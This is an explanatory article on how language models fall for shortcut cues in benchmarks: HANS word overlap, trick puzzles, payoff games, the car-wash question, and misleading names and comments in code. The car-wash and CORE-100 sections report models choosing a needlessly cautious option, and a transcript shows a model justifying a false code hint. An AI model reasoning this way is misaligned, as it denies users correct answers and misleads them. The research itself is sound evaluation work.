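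The evidence in HANS comes from comparing errors on its aligned and conflict halves. A model that guesses, or whose grammatical errors don't favor either answer, should get items in both halves wrong about equally often. But BERT got 5% of the aligned lexical overlap items wrong and 84% of the conflict ones.

People's errors looked quite different. The 95 crowd workers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept were right 76% of the time overall, with similar scores on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. Similar scores on the two types of pair can still hide a shortcut that people use on a few templates. In an earlier psychology experiment, some readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin, as the subsequence rule predicts.

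### A preference for answering "entailment"

The gap between the two halves could also come from a *response bias*, a preference for one answer whatever the question. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would score 100% on aligned items and 0% on conflict items without using word overlap.

A model can score far below chance by giving the same answer to every pair. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tested whether NLI models detect that "caused the car to stop", unlike "stopped the car", hints at something unusual. The correct label was always "entailment" or "contradiction". One model, DeBERTa, answered "neutral" to all 188 pairs and so scored 0%.

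HANS alone can't separate response bias from reliance on overlap, because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in all 30,000 pairs. It lacks a control set of matching pairs without full overlap. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails neither "The lawyer visited the doctors" nor "The lawyer visited the bankers", but only the second hypothesis contains a word that the premise lacks. A model that labels only the first as entailed is responding to overlap, while one that labels both as entailed probably has a response bias.

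Ordinary MNLI pairs can partly serve this purpose. MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 33%. The four models scored between 67% and 84%, so none was answering "entailment" to everything. They could still have defaulted to that answer on HANS's short and rather odd sentences, and only matched pairs would show this.

Results from two chat models show how much the control matters. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combined HANS items with other tests and a balanced sample of ordinary MNLI pairs. The figures below are for prompts with three worked examples, and the HANS figures are averages over the three heuristics.

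| | HANS, aligned | HANS, conflict | Ordinary MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 100% | 0% | 36% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 100% | 3% | 58% |

ChatGLM3 and LLaMA2 perform almost identically on HANS. ChatGLM3 scores 36% on ordinary sentence pairs, close to what it would get by always giving the same answer, so response bias probably explains its HANS result. LLaMA2 scores 58% on ordinary pairs, too high for a constant answer, so a shortcut is the more likely explanation.

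Zhang and Pavlick (2025) provide more direct evidence that overlap can produce the HANS pattern. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, they trained Llama-2-7B on artificial pairs in which a hypothesis overlapped fully with its premise if and only if it was entailed. The model's accuracy on HANS's lexical overlap conflict items fell towards zero. The three labels were equally common in the training data, so training rewarded a preference for "entailment" only on overlapping pairs. Overlap and entailment are much more weakly correlated in MNLI, so the experiment shows that such a correlation can produce the HANS pattern, but not how much of BERT's failure it explains.

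Overall accuracy on HANS is almost useless for detecting response bias. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT models that answered "entailment" to 94.7% of HANS pairs and scored 52%. When the researchers added a formal notation for each sentence's meaning to the input, the models answered "non-entailment" to about 87% of pairs and scored 47%. Accuracy fell by only five points even though the models' answers had almost completely reversed.

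### Adding counterexamples to the training data

McCoy and colleagues also retrained the four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and ESIM scored at least 99% on each, so they had not failed earlier because they were unable to represent the difference. DA still scored only 26% on lexical overlap conflict items. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", and a better training set can't remove that error.

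To check whether the models had simply memorised the templates, the researchers retrained them with some templates left out and tested them on those. BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps it hadn't trained on. But when the only passive premises in its training had entailed hypotheses, it scored 0% on passives with non-entailed hypotheses. It also scored 0% when the two were reversed. The training meant to remove one shortcut had apparently taught BERT another, which was to answer from the presence of a passive.

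Some of the improvement carried over to sentences quite unlike those in HANS. On a separate set of comparison sentences (such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs with full word overlap rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### A hundred copies of the same model

BERT's 0% on subject-object swaps came from a single trained copy. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of training examples and the random starting values of the final layer, which picks the label. On MNLI's development set, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS's lexical overlap conflict items, they ranged from 5% to 55%, averaging 28%. On subject-object swaps alone, they ranged from 0% to 66%.

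Someone who trained only one copy could therefore have concluded either that BERT can't tell a subject from an object or that it usually can. Both kinds of copy fit the training data about equally well, because so few MNLI pairs contradict the overlap rule. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the more and less successful copies lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible network weights. This suggests each training run settled on one of two different solutions.

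Response bias alone can't explain why some of the 100 copies did better than others on conflict items. If the copies had differed only in how readily they answered "entailment", those that did better on conflict items should have done correspondingly worse on aligned ones. But every copy got at least 93% of the aligned lexical overlap items right. The best copy on conflict items answered "entailment" to at least 93% of the entailed pairs and only 45% of the non-entailed ones, while the worst did so for about 95% of both. The best copies must therefore have learned something about which pairs are entailed.

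What the 100 copies learned didn't extend to passives. Two HANS templates are almost identical in form. One pairs "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors", which follows from it. The other pairs "The senators were helped by the managers" with "The senators helped the managers", which doesn't. Every copy scored at least 99% on the first template and at most 4% on the second.

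Attempts to remove the shortcut can leave this variation in place or increase it. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 9.5% (± 9.8 points) on the lexical overlap conflict items after ordinary training. A method that finds shortcuts and discourages the model from using them raised the score to 54%, but the spread grew to 19 points. A gain of a few points on these items in a single run could easily be luck.

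### Chatbots and other newer models

Newer language models can be tested on HANS with a prompt, without special training. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave several of them eight worked examples from MNLI. GPT-4 scored between 94% and 100% on the aligned items for each heuristic. On conflict items, it scored 94% for lexical overlap but only 48% for subsequence and 49% for constituent. A uniform preference for "yes" would have lowered all three conflict scores, so the result suggests more specific trouble with the two narrower rules, subsequence and constituent. GPT-4 may also have answered "yes" by default whenever the grammar was hard.

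The prompt makes a large difference. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose among MNLI's three labels, with no worked examples. It scored 100% on lexical overlap conflict items, 74% on subsequence items and 80% on constituent items. With three worked examples, its constituent score rose to 92%. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap between their results.

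Some models lean towards "non-entailment", which makes them look resistant to the shortcut. Here is how often two of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested answered "entailment" to lexical overlap pairs, without worked examples:

| | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99% | 58% | 41 points |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 4% | 50 points |

Judging by the difference between the columns, LLaMA2 and Mistral tell entailed from non-entailed pairs about equally well and differ mainly in which answer they favour. Mistral scores 96% on the conflict items and LLaMA2 scores 42%, but Mistral also rejects almost half of the hypotheses that do follow, so the gap on the conflict items doesn't show that only LLaMA2 relies on overlap.

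Testers can sometimes correct for such a preference. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model strongly favoured one label when given no worked examples. With two examples, it scored 70.2% on HANS, or 73% when both examples had the same label. With more examples and an adjusted threshold for choosing between the labels, it reached 78.6%. These changes did not alter the model's weights, so some of its earlier errors must have come from the way it chose between answers.

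Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers did not reliably help. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, when the worked examples given to an early GPT-3 model included written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 56% to 99% on aligned items but fell from 82% to 2% on conflict items. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on the heuristics. Since the model was now answering "yes" to nearly every item, response bias would explain the figures just as well.

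Under the same conditions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8% on aligned items and 9% on conflict items. Many of its replies probably contained no usable yes or no, since scores this low would otherwise mean that it chose the wrong answer nearly every time. The older models had to pick a label, but a chatbot can write anything, so an error on a conflict item may not be the answer the word-overlap rule gives. Testers need to count unusable replies separately.

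More recent papers often give only an overall score. Min and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without worked examples. The HANS score could mean 100% on aligned items and 64% on conflict items, or the reverse. When the researchers added their formal notation to the prompt, the HANS score rose to 87%, but the MNLI score fell to 75%. They attribute the change to more frequent "non-entailment" answers rather than to a better grasp of the sentences. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 1B scored 52% on HANS, which could reflect guessing, the overlap rule or a constant answer.

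HANS has been public since 2019, so a new model might have seen its items in training. In the one direct check, reported in *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of two models they had trained and found little or no trace of HANS.

*BIS Reasoning 1.0* tests stronger models, including versions of GPT-5, on a related task where the cue is prior belief rather than word overlap. The task uses Japanese syllogisms whose conclusions are hard to believe but follow logically. A model relying on the cue would answer that the conclusion doesn't follow. Models built for reasoning scored almost perfectly, with Qwen3-32B at about 99%, so they evidently don't reject valid conclusions just for being unbelievable. But a model that accepted every conclusion would also do well, so the test needs invalid syllogisms too.

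## Questions and games with a tempting wrong answer

Each HANS question has only one possible wrong answer, but a puzzle with a numerical answer has many, so testers can count the tempting wrong answer separately from the rest. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005 to study human reasoning, consists of such puzzles. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The tempting answer is 10 cents, from subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. But then the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

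The phrase "more than" is the cue, and 10 cents is the cue answer. The other two CRT puzzles also have tempting wrong answers. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines need 5 minutes to make 100 widgets, though 100 minutes fits the pattern of the numbers. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days, it covers half the lake after 47 days, not 24.

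### Correct, intuitive and other answers

The original puzzles were probably in the models' training data, so Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new ones on the same three patterns. They scored each answer as correct, intuitive (the cue answer) or atypical (any other wrong answer):

| | Correct | Intuitive | Other |
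|---|---|---|---|
| People (455) | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

These models are long out of date, but their errors are still instructive. Models older and smaller than davinci-003 also did badly, but most of their wrong answers were vague replies like "a lot" or numbers other than the intuitive one. The earliest models gave the intuitive answer less than 5% of the time. A model has to follow the lily-pad puzzle fairly well before it can wrongly halve 48, so a rise in cue-consistent errors can indicate growing ability.

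The scoring also shows that a change of prompt can reduce intuitive answers more than it increases correct ones. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive answers fell from 80% to 29%. Correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, and other errors rose from 15% to 43%.

However, models don't always make the same mistakes as people. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested older models on tasks from research on human biases, and most of their wrong answers were not the ones that biased people give. GPT-3.5 gave the human-like wrong answer more often than the other models, but in only 21.7% of its responses.

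An intuitive answer can also come from missing knowledge. Hagendorff and colleagues asked models which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". The church is in Barcelona, and a careful reader should object. A model that answers "Antoni Gaudí" may have overlooked the false detail, or it may lack the correct location. So whenever a model gave the intuitive answer, the researchers reset it and asked where the church is. If it couldn't answer correctly, they moved its original answer to the atypical category.

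### A model that chooses without writing

*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* applied the same scoring to Jev, a commercial model that takes a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each, without reasoning text. On the 150 CRT puzzles, Jev chose among the correct answer, the intuitive answer and two other wrong answers. It was right 99% of the time. It was also right on 96% of control versions in which the intuitive answer was correct, so it wasn't just avoiding answers that look like traps.

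Listing the options makes the puzzles much easier. Jev only had to check that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat cost $1.10 together, while the people in the 2023 study had to come up with the 5 cents themselves. The researchers expected Jev to have more trouble when the right choice depends on something the input doesn't state, such as what another player will do.

They tested this with games in which two players, Row and Column, each choose one of three actions at the same time. Jev plays Row, can see all the payoffs, and knows that Column is rational. Here are two of Row's actions from one game. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

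| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R | Row's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays B | 54, 21 | 2, 9 | 83, 34 | 46.3 |
| Row plays C | 86, 56 | 85, 0 | 62, 99 | 77.7 |

If Row plays its third action, A, and Column plays R, Row gets 12 and Column gets 94. R is Column's best choice whatever Row does, so a rational Column plays R. Row should therefore choose B, which gives it 83 against R, compared with 62 for C. But C has the highest average payoff (A's can't exceed 70, because payoffs stop at 99), so it would be the best choice if Column picked at random. Jev gave C a probability of 79% and B 13%.

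The researchers specified in advance that the shortcut was choosing the highest average. In 180 of the 210 games they generated, Row's best action depended on what Column would do. They labelled these games "misleading" (conflict items) if the shortcut picked a wrong action and "aligned" if it picked the right one. When the games were grouped by how many steps of reasoning about Column they required, Jev chose correctly in 77–93% of aligned games and 28–37% of misleading ones, but the number of steps made no detectable difference.

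Jev's errors in the misleading games show that it was not just guessing among the three actions. It picked the tempting action in 53–71% of games, while a guesser would pick it in a third. Accuracy alone suggests guessing, which would score 33%.

In the other 30 games, Row had a *dominant* action, one with a higher payoff than the others whatever Column does. Jev got all of these right, which the researchers count as evidence that it can judge what the input describes. But the shortcut would also have scored 100%, because a dominant action always has the highest average payoff. When the researchers asked Jev directly to name an action of Column's that was worse than another whatever Row did, it answered correctly only 19% of the time.

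The second test used ALFWorld, a text game of household chores in which the player picks the next command from a list. The shortcut is to pick a command that mentions an object or place named in the task. If the task is "put a clean butterknife in drawer" and the knife is dirty, the player should first go to the sink, which the task doesn't mention. Jev went to the drawer instead. It chose the drawer again once the knife was clean, when that was the right move.

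The researchers wrote the ALFWorld rule while studying one set of games and tested it on another. When a later step depended on the current one, Jev chose correctly 99% of the time if the shortcut was right and 36% if it was wrong. At the misleading steps, it picked a tempting command 56% of the time.

### How many errors a tempting option gets anyway

In the misleading games, 90% of Jev's errors were the tempting action. Each game had two wrong actions, so an even spread would have put half of the errors there. In ALFWorld, 89% of the errors at misleading steps were tempting commands, compared with about one in eight under an even spread.

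An even spread is only a rough baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. In the game above, C is also the safest choice, so a player who only wanted to avoid the worst outcome would choose it too. C's payoff is at least 62, while B's can be as low as 2 and A's is 12 against R. Across all the games, average payoff predicted 77% of Jev's choices, and the worst possible payoff predicted 66%. The average is the better explanation, but the two rules often lead to the same choice.

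The problem is worse in ALFWorld, which can list dozens of commands, many of them pointless at a given moment. A player who wrongly believed the knife was already clean would go straight to the drawer without matching any words, and such errors would easily exceed the one-in-eight baseline. A fairer baseline would be how often errors fall on the same option when the cue is removed. A later section covers formal corrections of this kind.

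The larger the gap in average payoff between the top action and the next one, the worse Jev did in misleading games and the better it did in aligned ones. This evidence doesn't depend on a baseline, and it is hard to explain unless Jev was responding to the averages or something close to them.

For ALFWorld, the researchers changed only the wording of the task. Rewriting "put a clean butterknife in drawer" as "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer", and other tasks in the same way, raised accuracy at misleading steps from 6% to 73%. Both versions name the same object and place, so the shortcut leads to the same wrong command for both and can't explain the difference. Jev seems to follow the order in which the task mentions the actions. With the wording "put some butterknife in drawer after cleaning it", accuracy was only 24%.

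### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Jev might choose C because it can't work out what Column will do, or because it can but doesn't use the prediction when choosing. To find out which, the researchers asked Jev in a separate call what Column would play. They also tried adding Column's correct action to the original question, and adding Jev's own prediction instead. In ALFWorld, the missing piece was the next subgoal, such as cleaning the knife. These are the results for misleading games and steps:

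| | Predicts the missing piece when asked | Chooses correctly without it | Chooses correctly when given it | Chooses correctly when given its own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 90% | 33% | 98% | 94% |
| ALFWorld, task lists the actions in order | 100% | 68% | 86% | 86% |
| ALFWorld, task states only the goal | 33% | 6% | 92% | 33% |

In the games, Jev could usually predict Column's action but evidently didn't use the prediction. It chose correctly about as often when its separate prediction was right (32%) as when the prediction was wrong (35%). When the researchers added one of its wrong predictions to the question, Jev used it, choosing the best response to the predicted action in 24 of 26 cases.

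In the last row, where the task stated only the goal, Jev usually couldn't name the next subgoal, and giving it its own answer left accuracy at 33%. Jev lacked the knowledge, at least for that wording, and only the correct subgoal helped. Accuracy without the missing piece was low in both the first and last rows, and only the follow-up questions show that the causes differ.

The 90% may overstate what Jev knew about Column's play. Jev mostly predicted that Column would play the action with the highest average payoff for Column, the same kind of shortcut it used for its own choices. That prediction is right in 73 of the 90 misleading games. In the other 17, Jev was right only 55% of the time. The separate question also listed Column's payoffs action by action, while the options in the original question listed Row's. Jev may have needed to see Column's payoffs laid out this way to make the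 prediction, and so may not have had it available when answering the original question.

The study covers one version of one model. Its authors haven't tested whether other models that answer without reasoning text behave the same way.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question about washing a car spread on social media. The user says the car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a follow-up test reliably said to drive. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) prints two replies that recommend walking, one of which gives difficulty walking as the only reason to drive.

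The short distance is the cue, and "walk" is the cue answer. As in HANS, only one error is possible, and a model could avoid it by always recommending driving. Li and colleagues therefore also ask about walking to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The cue answer is right for this question, and a model that still recommends driving wasn't basing its answer on where the car needs to be.

They first measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" when answering without writing anything first. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. A model that understood the problem should prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, each model's preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car wash only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant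 amount. Six of the models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" for all six wordings of the car-wash question. But it had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so the usual small shift was enough to change its answer to "drive". When it could write out its answers to a wider range of similar questions, it got only 32% right.

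Those questions come from the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 prompts. In 142 of them, a tempting option fails because of a requirement the prompt doesn't state. In some, as in the car-wash question, something has to be at the destination. In others, a shop might be closed or not offer the service. Li and colleagues ran 14 models ten times on each prompt. The models averaged 84% on these 142 prompts but only 62% on the car-wash type. On scenarios written with cues of different strengths, accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest.

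HOB also has versions without the hidden requirement, on which the models averaged 74%. This suggests that some models favour the more cautious option even without the requirement. But these versions often change much more than the requirement. Only 4 of 100 pairs the researchers checked met their standard for a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ in almost nothing except the fact being tested.

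So they built a second benchmark, CORE-100, with 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" is enough to reverse the right answer, because a lamp isn't too heavy to carry. Human raters had to agree on the answer to both versions before a pair was included. The table gives the accuracy of five of the ten models tested, all as they stood in July 2026:

| | Conflict items | Aligned items | Conflict items of the car-wash type |
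|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 28% |

All ten models did worse on aligned items than on conflict items. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that mattered, but in 18% of trials it acted on one that no longer applied. The raters did so in about 10% of trials, but that figure understates how often they make this mistake, because pairs were included based on the raters' agreement.

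Li and colleagues' conclusion that leading models haven't solved the car-wash problem is true of GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the 16 scenarios of this type. On HOB's longer list, those two scored 91% and 81% in free-text answers. Models released since July 2026 may do better, but they may also have seen the question in training because it was so widely shared.

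### Getting models to notice the car

In most of these failures, models seem to have the relevant knowledge but not use it. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the requirement, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on conflict items rose from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made no difference.

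Prompts can also help without stating the requirement. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. With no added instructions, it never gave the correct answer, which was to drive. Adding details such as the car's model and where it was parked raised its score to 30%, and an instruction to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%. But in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with this instruction alone and only 0% to 30% when the instruction was part of a larger prompt written for a real product.

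Neither study included a version in which walking was right, so a prompt that just pushed the model towards "drive" would have scored equally well. Li and colleagues found that a prompt can shift a model towards one answer in this way. They told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. Its accuracy on conflict items barely changed, but it needlessly chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often on aligned items. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt in their main analysis produced a statistically reliable improvement across both kinds of item, an improvement of four points.

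Sonnet 4.6's perfect score probably reflects more than a push towards driving, since all 100 of its replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

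## Code whose names or comments contradict what it does

Li and colleagues needed human raters to agree on the answer to a question about couches or car washes before they could use it. With code, testers can run the program to see what it returns, then add a name or comment that suggests a different result.

### A function that adds but has "product" in its name

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of this kind on Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write programs from English descriptions. They took simple arithmetic requests that Codex already handled correctly and added function names that contradicted them. For example, they asked for a program called `product_plus_2` that sums its inputs. The cue answer is a program that follows the name by multiplying the inputs and adding 2.

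They made 90 such prompts and varied where the name appeared:

| Position of the name | Correct | Matches the name | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 100% | – | 0% |
| Inside the English description | 4.4% | 80.0% | 15.6% |
| In the function's first line, below the description | 4.4% | 70.0% | 25.6% |
| Above the description | 4.6% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

The share of programs that matched the name fell from 80% to 52% as the name moved. Accuracy is practically the same in the last three rows, so accuracy alone would not show this change.

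Codex had solved all of these problems before the researchers added a name, so the other errors in the last column don't mean that the arithmetic was too hard for it. The contradictory name seems to have confused Codex even when it didn't write the program that the name described. Some of these errors may also come from the changed layout of the prompt. A version with a harmless name such as `f` would have shown whether they did.

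Jones and Steinhardt suggest that functions in the public code Codex learned from may match their names more often than their descriptions, which could explain its behaviour. Codex is long out of date, and the task is slightly unfair because a request for an adding function called `product_plus_2` is contradictory.

### Forty-five snippets in three versions

Asking a model what existing code returns avoids this problem, because the output doesn't depend on what anyone intended. Abdelsalam and colleagues did this with their 45 Python snippets, each of which comes in an aligned version, one with a changed word and one with changed code. The table shows how often four open models predicted the output correctly:

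| | Words and code agree | Changed word | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 89% | 44% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 64% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 36% | 33% |

On average, a conflict lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points. The researchers also labelled each output by whether it matched the cue or the code's execution. Up to 49% of outputs on conflicting snippets were errors that matched the cue, and these often outnumbered the correct answers. Other errors were also common. Mistral got only a third of the conflicting snippets right, so even if 49% of its outputs followed the cue, at least about 18% matched neither the cue nor the code.

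The changed-word column is the cleaner test. The code is identical to the aligned version and so is the correct output, which means that the code can't have become harder. A changed line of code may be harder to trace or less familiar, besides contradicting the words. That may be why Llama lost 20 points when the word changed and 40 when the code did. (A model can also drift towards a familiar program when no text is misleading, which is the subject of the next section.)

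The snippets have no version with neutral names, so the 39.7-point difference combines the effect of losing an accurate name with the effect of being misled by a false one. Suppose CodeLlama would score 60% with meaningless names. Then 29 of the 45 points it lost when the name became false would come from losing the accurate name, and the other 16 from being misled.

### Tests written for the wrong behaviour

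Abdelsalam and colleagues also asked each model to write three unit tests per snippet. A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. When words and code agreed, between 78% and 90% of the tests passed. The pass rate fell by 19 to 32 percentage points when a word had changed and by 30 to 44 when the code had changed.

Between 18% and 42% of the checks on conflicting snippets expected the result that the cue suggested, while 9% to 23% were wrong in some other way. Up to 15% were non-diagnostic, meaning that they passed but would also have passed if the code did what the cue suggested. For example, a check that `sum_even` returns 2 for [1, 2, 1] passes either way. These checks count as correct, so the pass rate overstates how often the models followed the code.

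A cue-consistent check is less clearly a mistake. If the name is right and the code has a bug, a check that expects the sum of the even numbers will fail and expose the bug, which is what tests are for. Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their snippets settles which behaviour the programmer intended. The labels still show which source the model followed. A non-diagnostic check is unhelpful whichever source is right, because it doesn't reveal the disagreement.

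### How far to trust the 40-point fall

The size of the fall depends partly on how the researchers chose the snippets. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered the aligned version correctly and gave the cue answer on the conflicting one. For each kind of conflict, the four models gave 180 answers on 45 snippets, so at least 45 of the 180 must be cue-consistent errors. Unless some models did better on conflicting snippets than on aligned ones, the rule alone produces an average fall of 25 points.

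The actual fall is well above that minimum and substantial in all four models. But it isn't an estimate of how often badly named code would mislead a model in ordinary use. The unit tests are somewhat better evidence, because the researchers selected snippets by their effect on output prediction, not on test writing.

Some snippets have only two possible outputs, such as True and False. For these, as for HANS, comparing results with those on aligned items gives better evidence than the label on any single error. The paper doesn't give the proportion of such snippets.

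The four models are also small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and old (from 2023 and 2024). The researchers chose them partly because their next experiment needed access to a model's internal numbers and had to keep the amount of computing manageable.

### Swapping numbers between two runs

The next experiment used *activation patching* to find where in the model the changed word or code affects the answer. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers (28 in Qwen2.5, 32 in the other three). Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Activation patching copies one of these lists from one run of the model into another.

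For a pair of snippets that differ only in the word "even" or "odd", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the "even" snippet and store its numbers for every token at every layer.
2. Do the same with the "odd" snippet.
3. Run the "odd" snippet again, but at one token and one layer, substitute the stored numbers from the "even" run. Then let the model finish as usual.
4. Measure how far its preference between the two candidate outputs has moved towards its preference in the "even" run.
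5. Repeat this for every layer and every token from the changed word onwards, then do it all in the opposite direction.

The tokens of the two snippets have to line up, so the researchers only made edits that kept the token count the same.

Step 4 produces a recovery score. If *m* is the model's score for True minus its score for False, then in essence

recovery = (m_patched − m_odd) / (m_even − m_odd)

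Suppose *m* is 3 in the "even" run and −2 in the "odd" run, so the false word has reversed the answer. If substituting the numbers at one token raises *m* from −2 to 2, the recovery score is 4/5, or 0.8. A score of 0 means the substitution had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the other run's preference. The score becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ, because the denominator is close to zero. The researchers therefore checked their results with such pairs left out.

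In the early layers, the substitution worked best at the changed word or piece of code, typically at layer 2, with a median recovery of 1.01. In the late layers, around 23 to 26, it worked best at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, with a median of 1.00. In the middle layers, around 10 and 11, a few other tokens had a median recovery of 0.52. Abdelsalam and colleagues call these carrier tokens and counted only those with a recovery of at least 0.3. At least half of the 720 runs had no more than one carrier token. In the "even"/"odd" example, it was the `0` in the code that checks whether a number is even.

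The early and late results are close to what we would expect from any pair of prompts like these. Near the start, the two runs differ almost only at the changed word, so replacing its numbers nearly turns one prompt into the other. Near the end, the model computes its answer from the last token, so copying that token's numbers copies the answer. The carriers are more interesting because much of the changed word's effect was concentrated in a few places, when it could have been spread over all the code that follows the word.

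When the models wrote unit tests, the effect went through an additional stage. It appeared at carriers in the prompt around layers 8 to 10, then at carriers in the half-written test around layers 11 to 13, and finally where the models filled in the expected value.

None of this fully shows how a model reaches its answer. A model might trace the code correctly before the word "odd" overrides the result, or it might never trace the code at all. Either could produce a strong effect at the `0`. Patching replaces everything the model has stored at that point and doesn't identify which components wrote the information or how later layers use it.

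The results aren't specific to errors, either. The researchers patched pairs regardless of what the model had answered, and they report the same stages for changed words and changed code. They found where a small edit affects the model's choice of output, but not what distinguishes a model misled by the edit from one that handles it correctly. They present the method as a way to narrow the search for later work that traces individual components.

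### False comments in a larger benchmark

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on a much larger set of 1,279 questions about code. Its edits lowered the models' accuracy at predicting outputs by an average of 23.2% when they answered directly, and by 13.8% when they wrote out their reasoning first (chain of thought). These are relative falls, so a drop from 60% to about 46% counts as 23%.

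Not all of the edits involve misleading text. In an earlier version of the paper, which has nearly identical averages, Lam and colleagues give the falls for each kind:

| Edit | Weight in the average | Answering directly | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names, convoluted conditions and useless extra code | 1/2 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| False comments about the code | 1/8 | 24.1% | 14.9% |
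| False statements inside print commands | 1/8 | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| A comment with a wrong hint about the output | 1/4 | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Half of the average therefore comes from code that is only messy. When models answered directly, the edits with false text hurt performance about as much as the messy code did. Written reasoning helped most against wrong hints and least against false print statements, which models often worked into their reasoning as they stepped through the program.

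These figures measure lost accuracy, not how many errors match the false text. For most of the comments, those matches can't be counted. A typical comment says that a variable is never filled with data, which is false but doesn't imply any particular output, so there is no cue answer to compare errors with.

In slides about their study, Lam and colleagues show a program that returns −1 but has a comment hinting that the answer is 12. The slides also include a transcript in which Qwen2.5-72B tries to justify a false hint, so models do sometimes adopt the hints. Testers could measure how often by counting answers that match the hint, such as 12 here, but the main results only record whether the model gave the correct answer.

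An accuracy loss can still show that hints caused a model's errors, as it does for o3-mini, an OpenAI model built to reason before answering. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini correctly answered all 479 questions based on human-written programs, but wrong hints lowered its score by 28 points. Because it made no errors without the hints, they must have caused nearly all of the new ones, whether or not its answers matched the hints. More reasoning didn't reduce the loss, which was only 20 points at low effort. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, lost about one point or less on the same questions.

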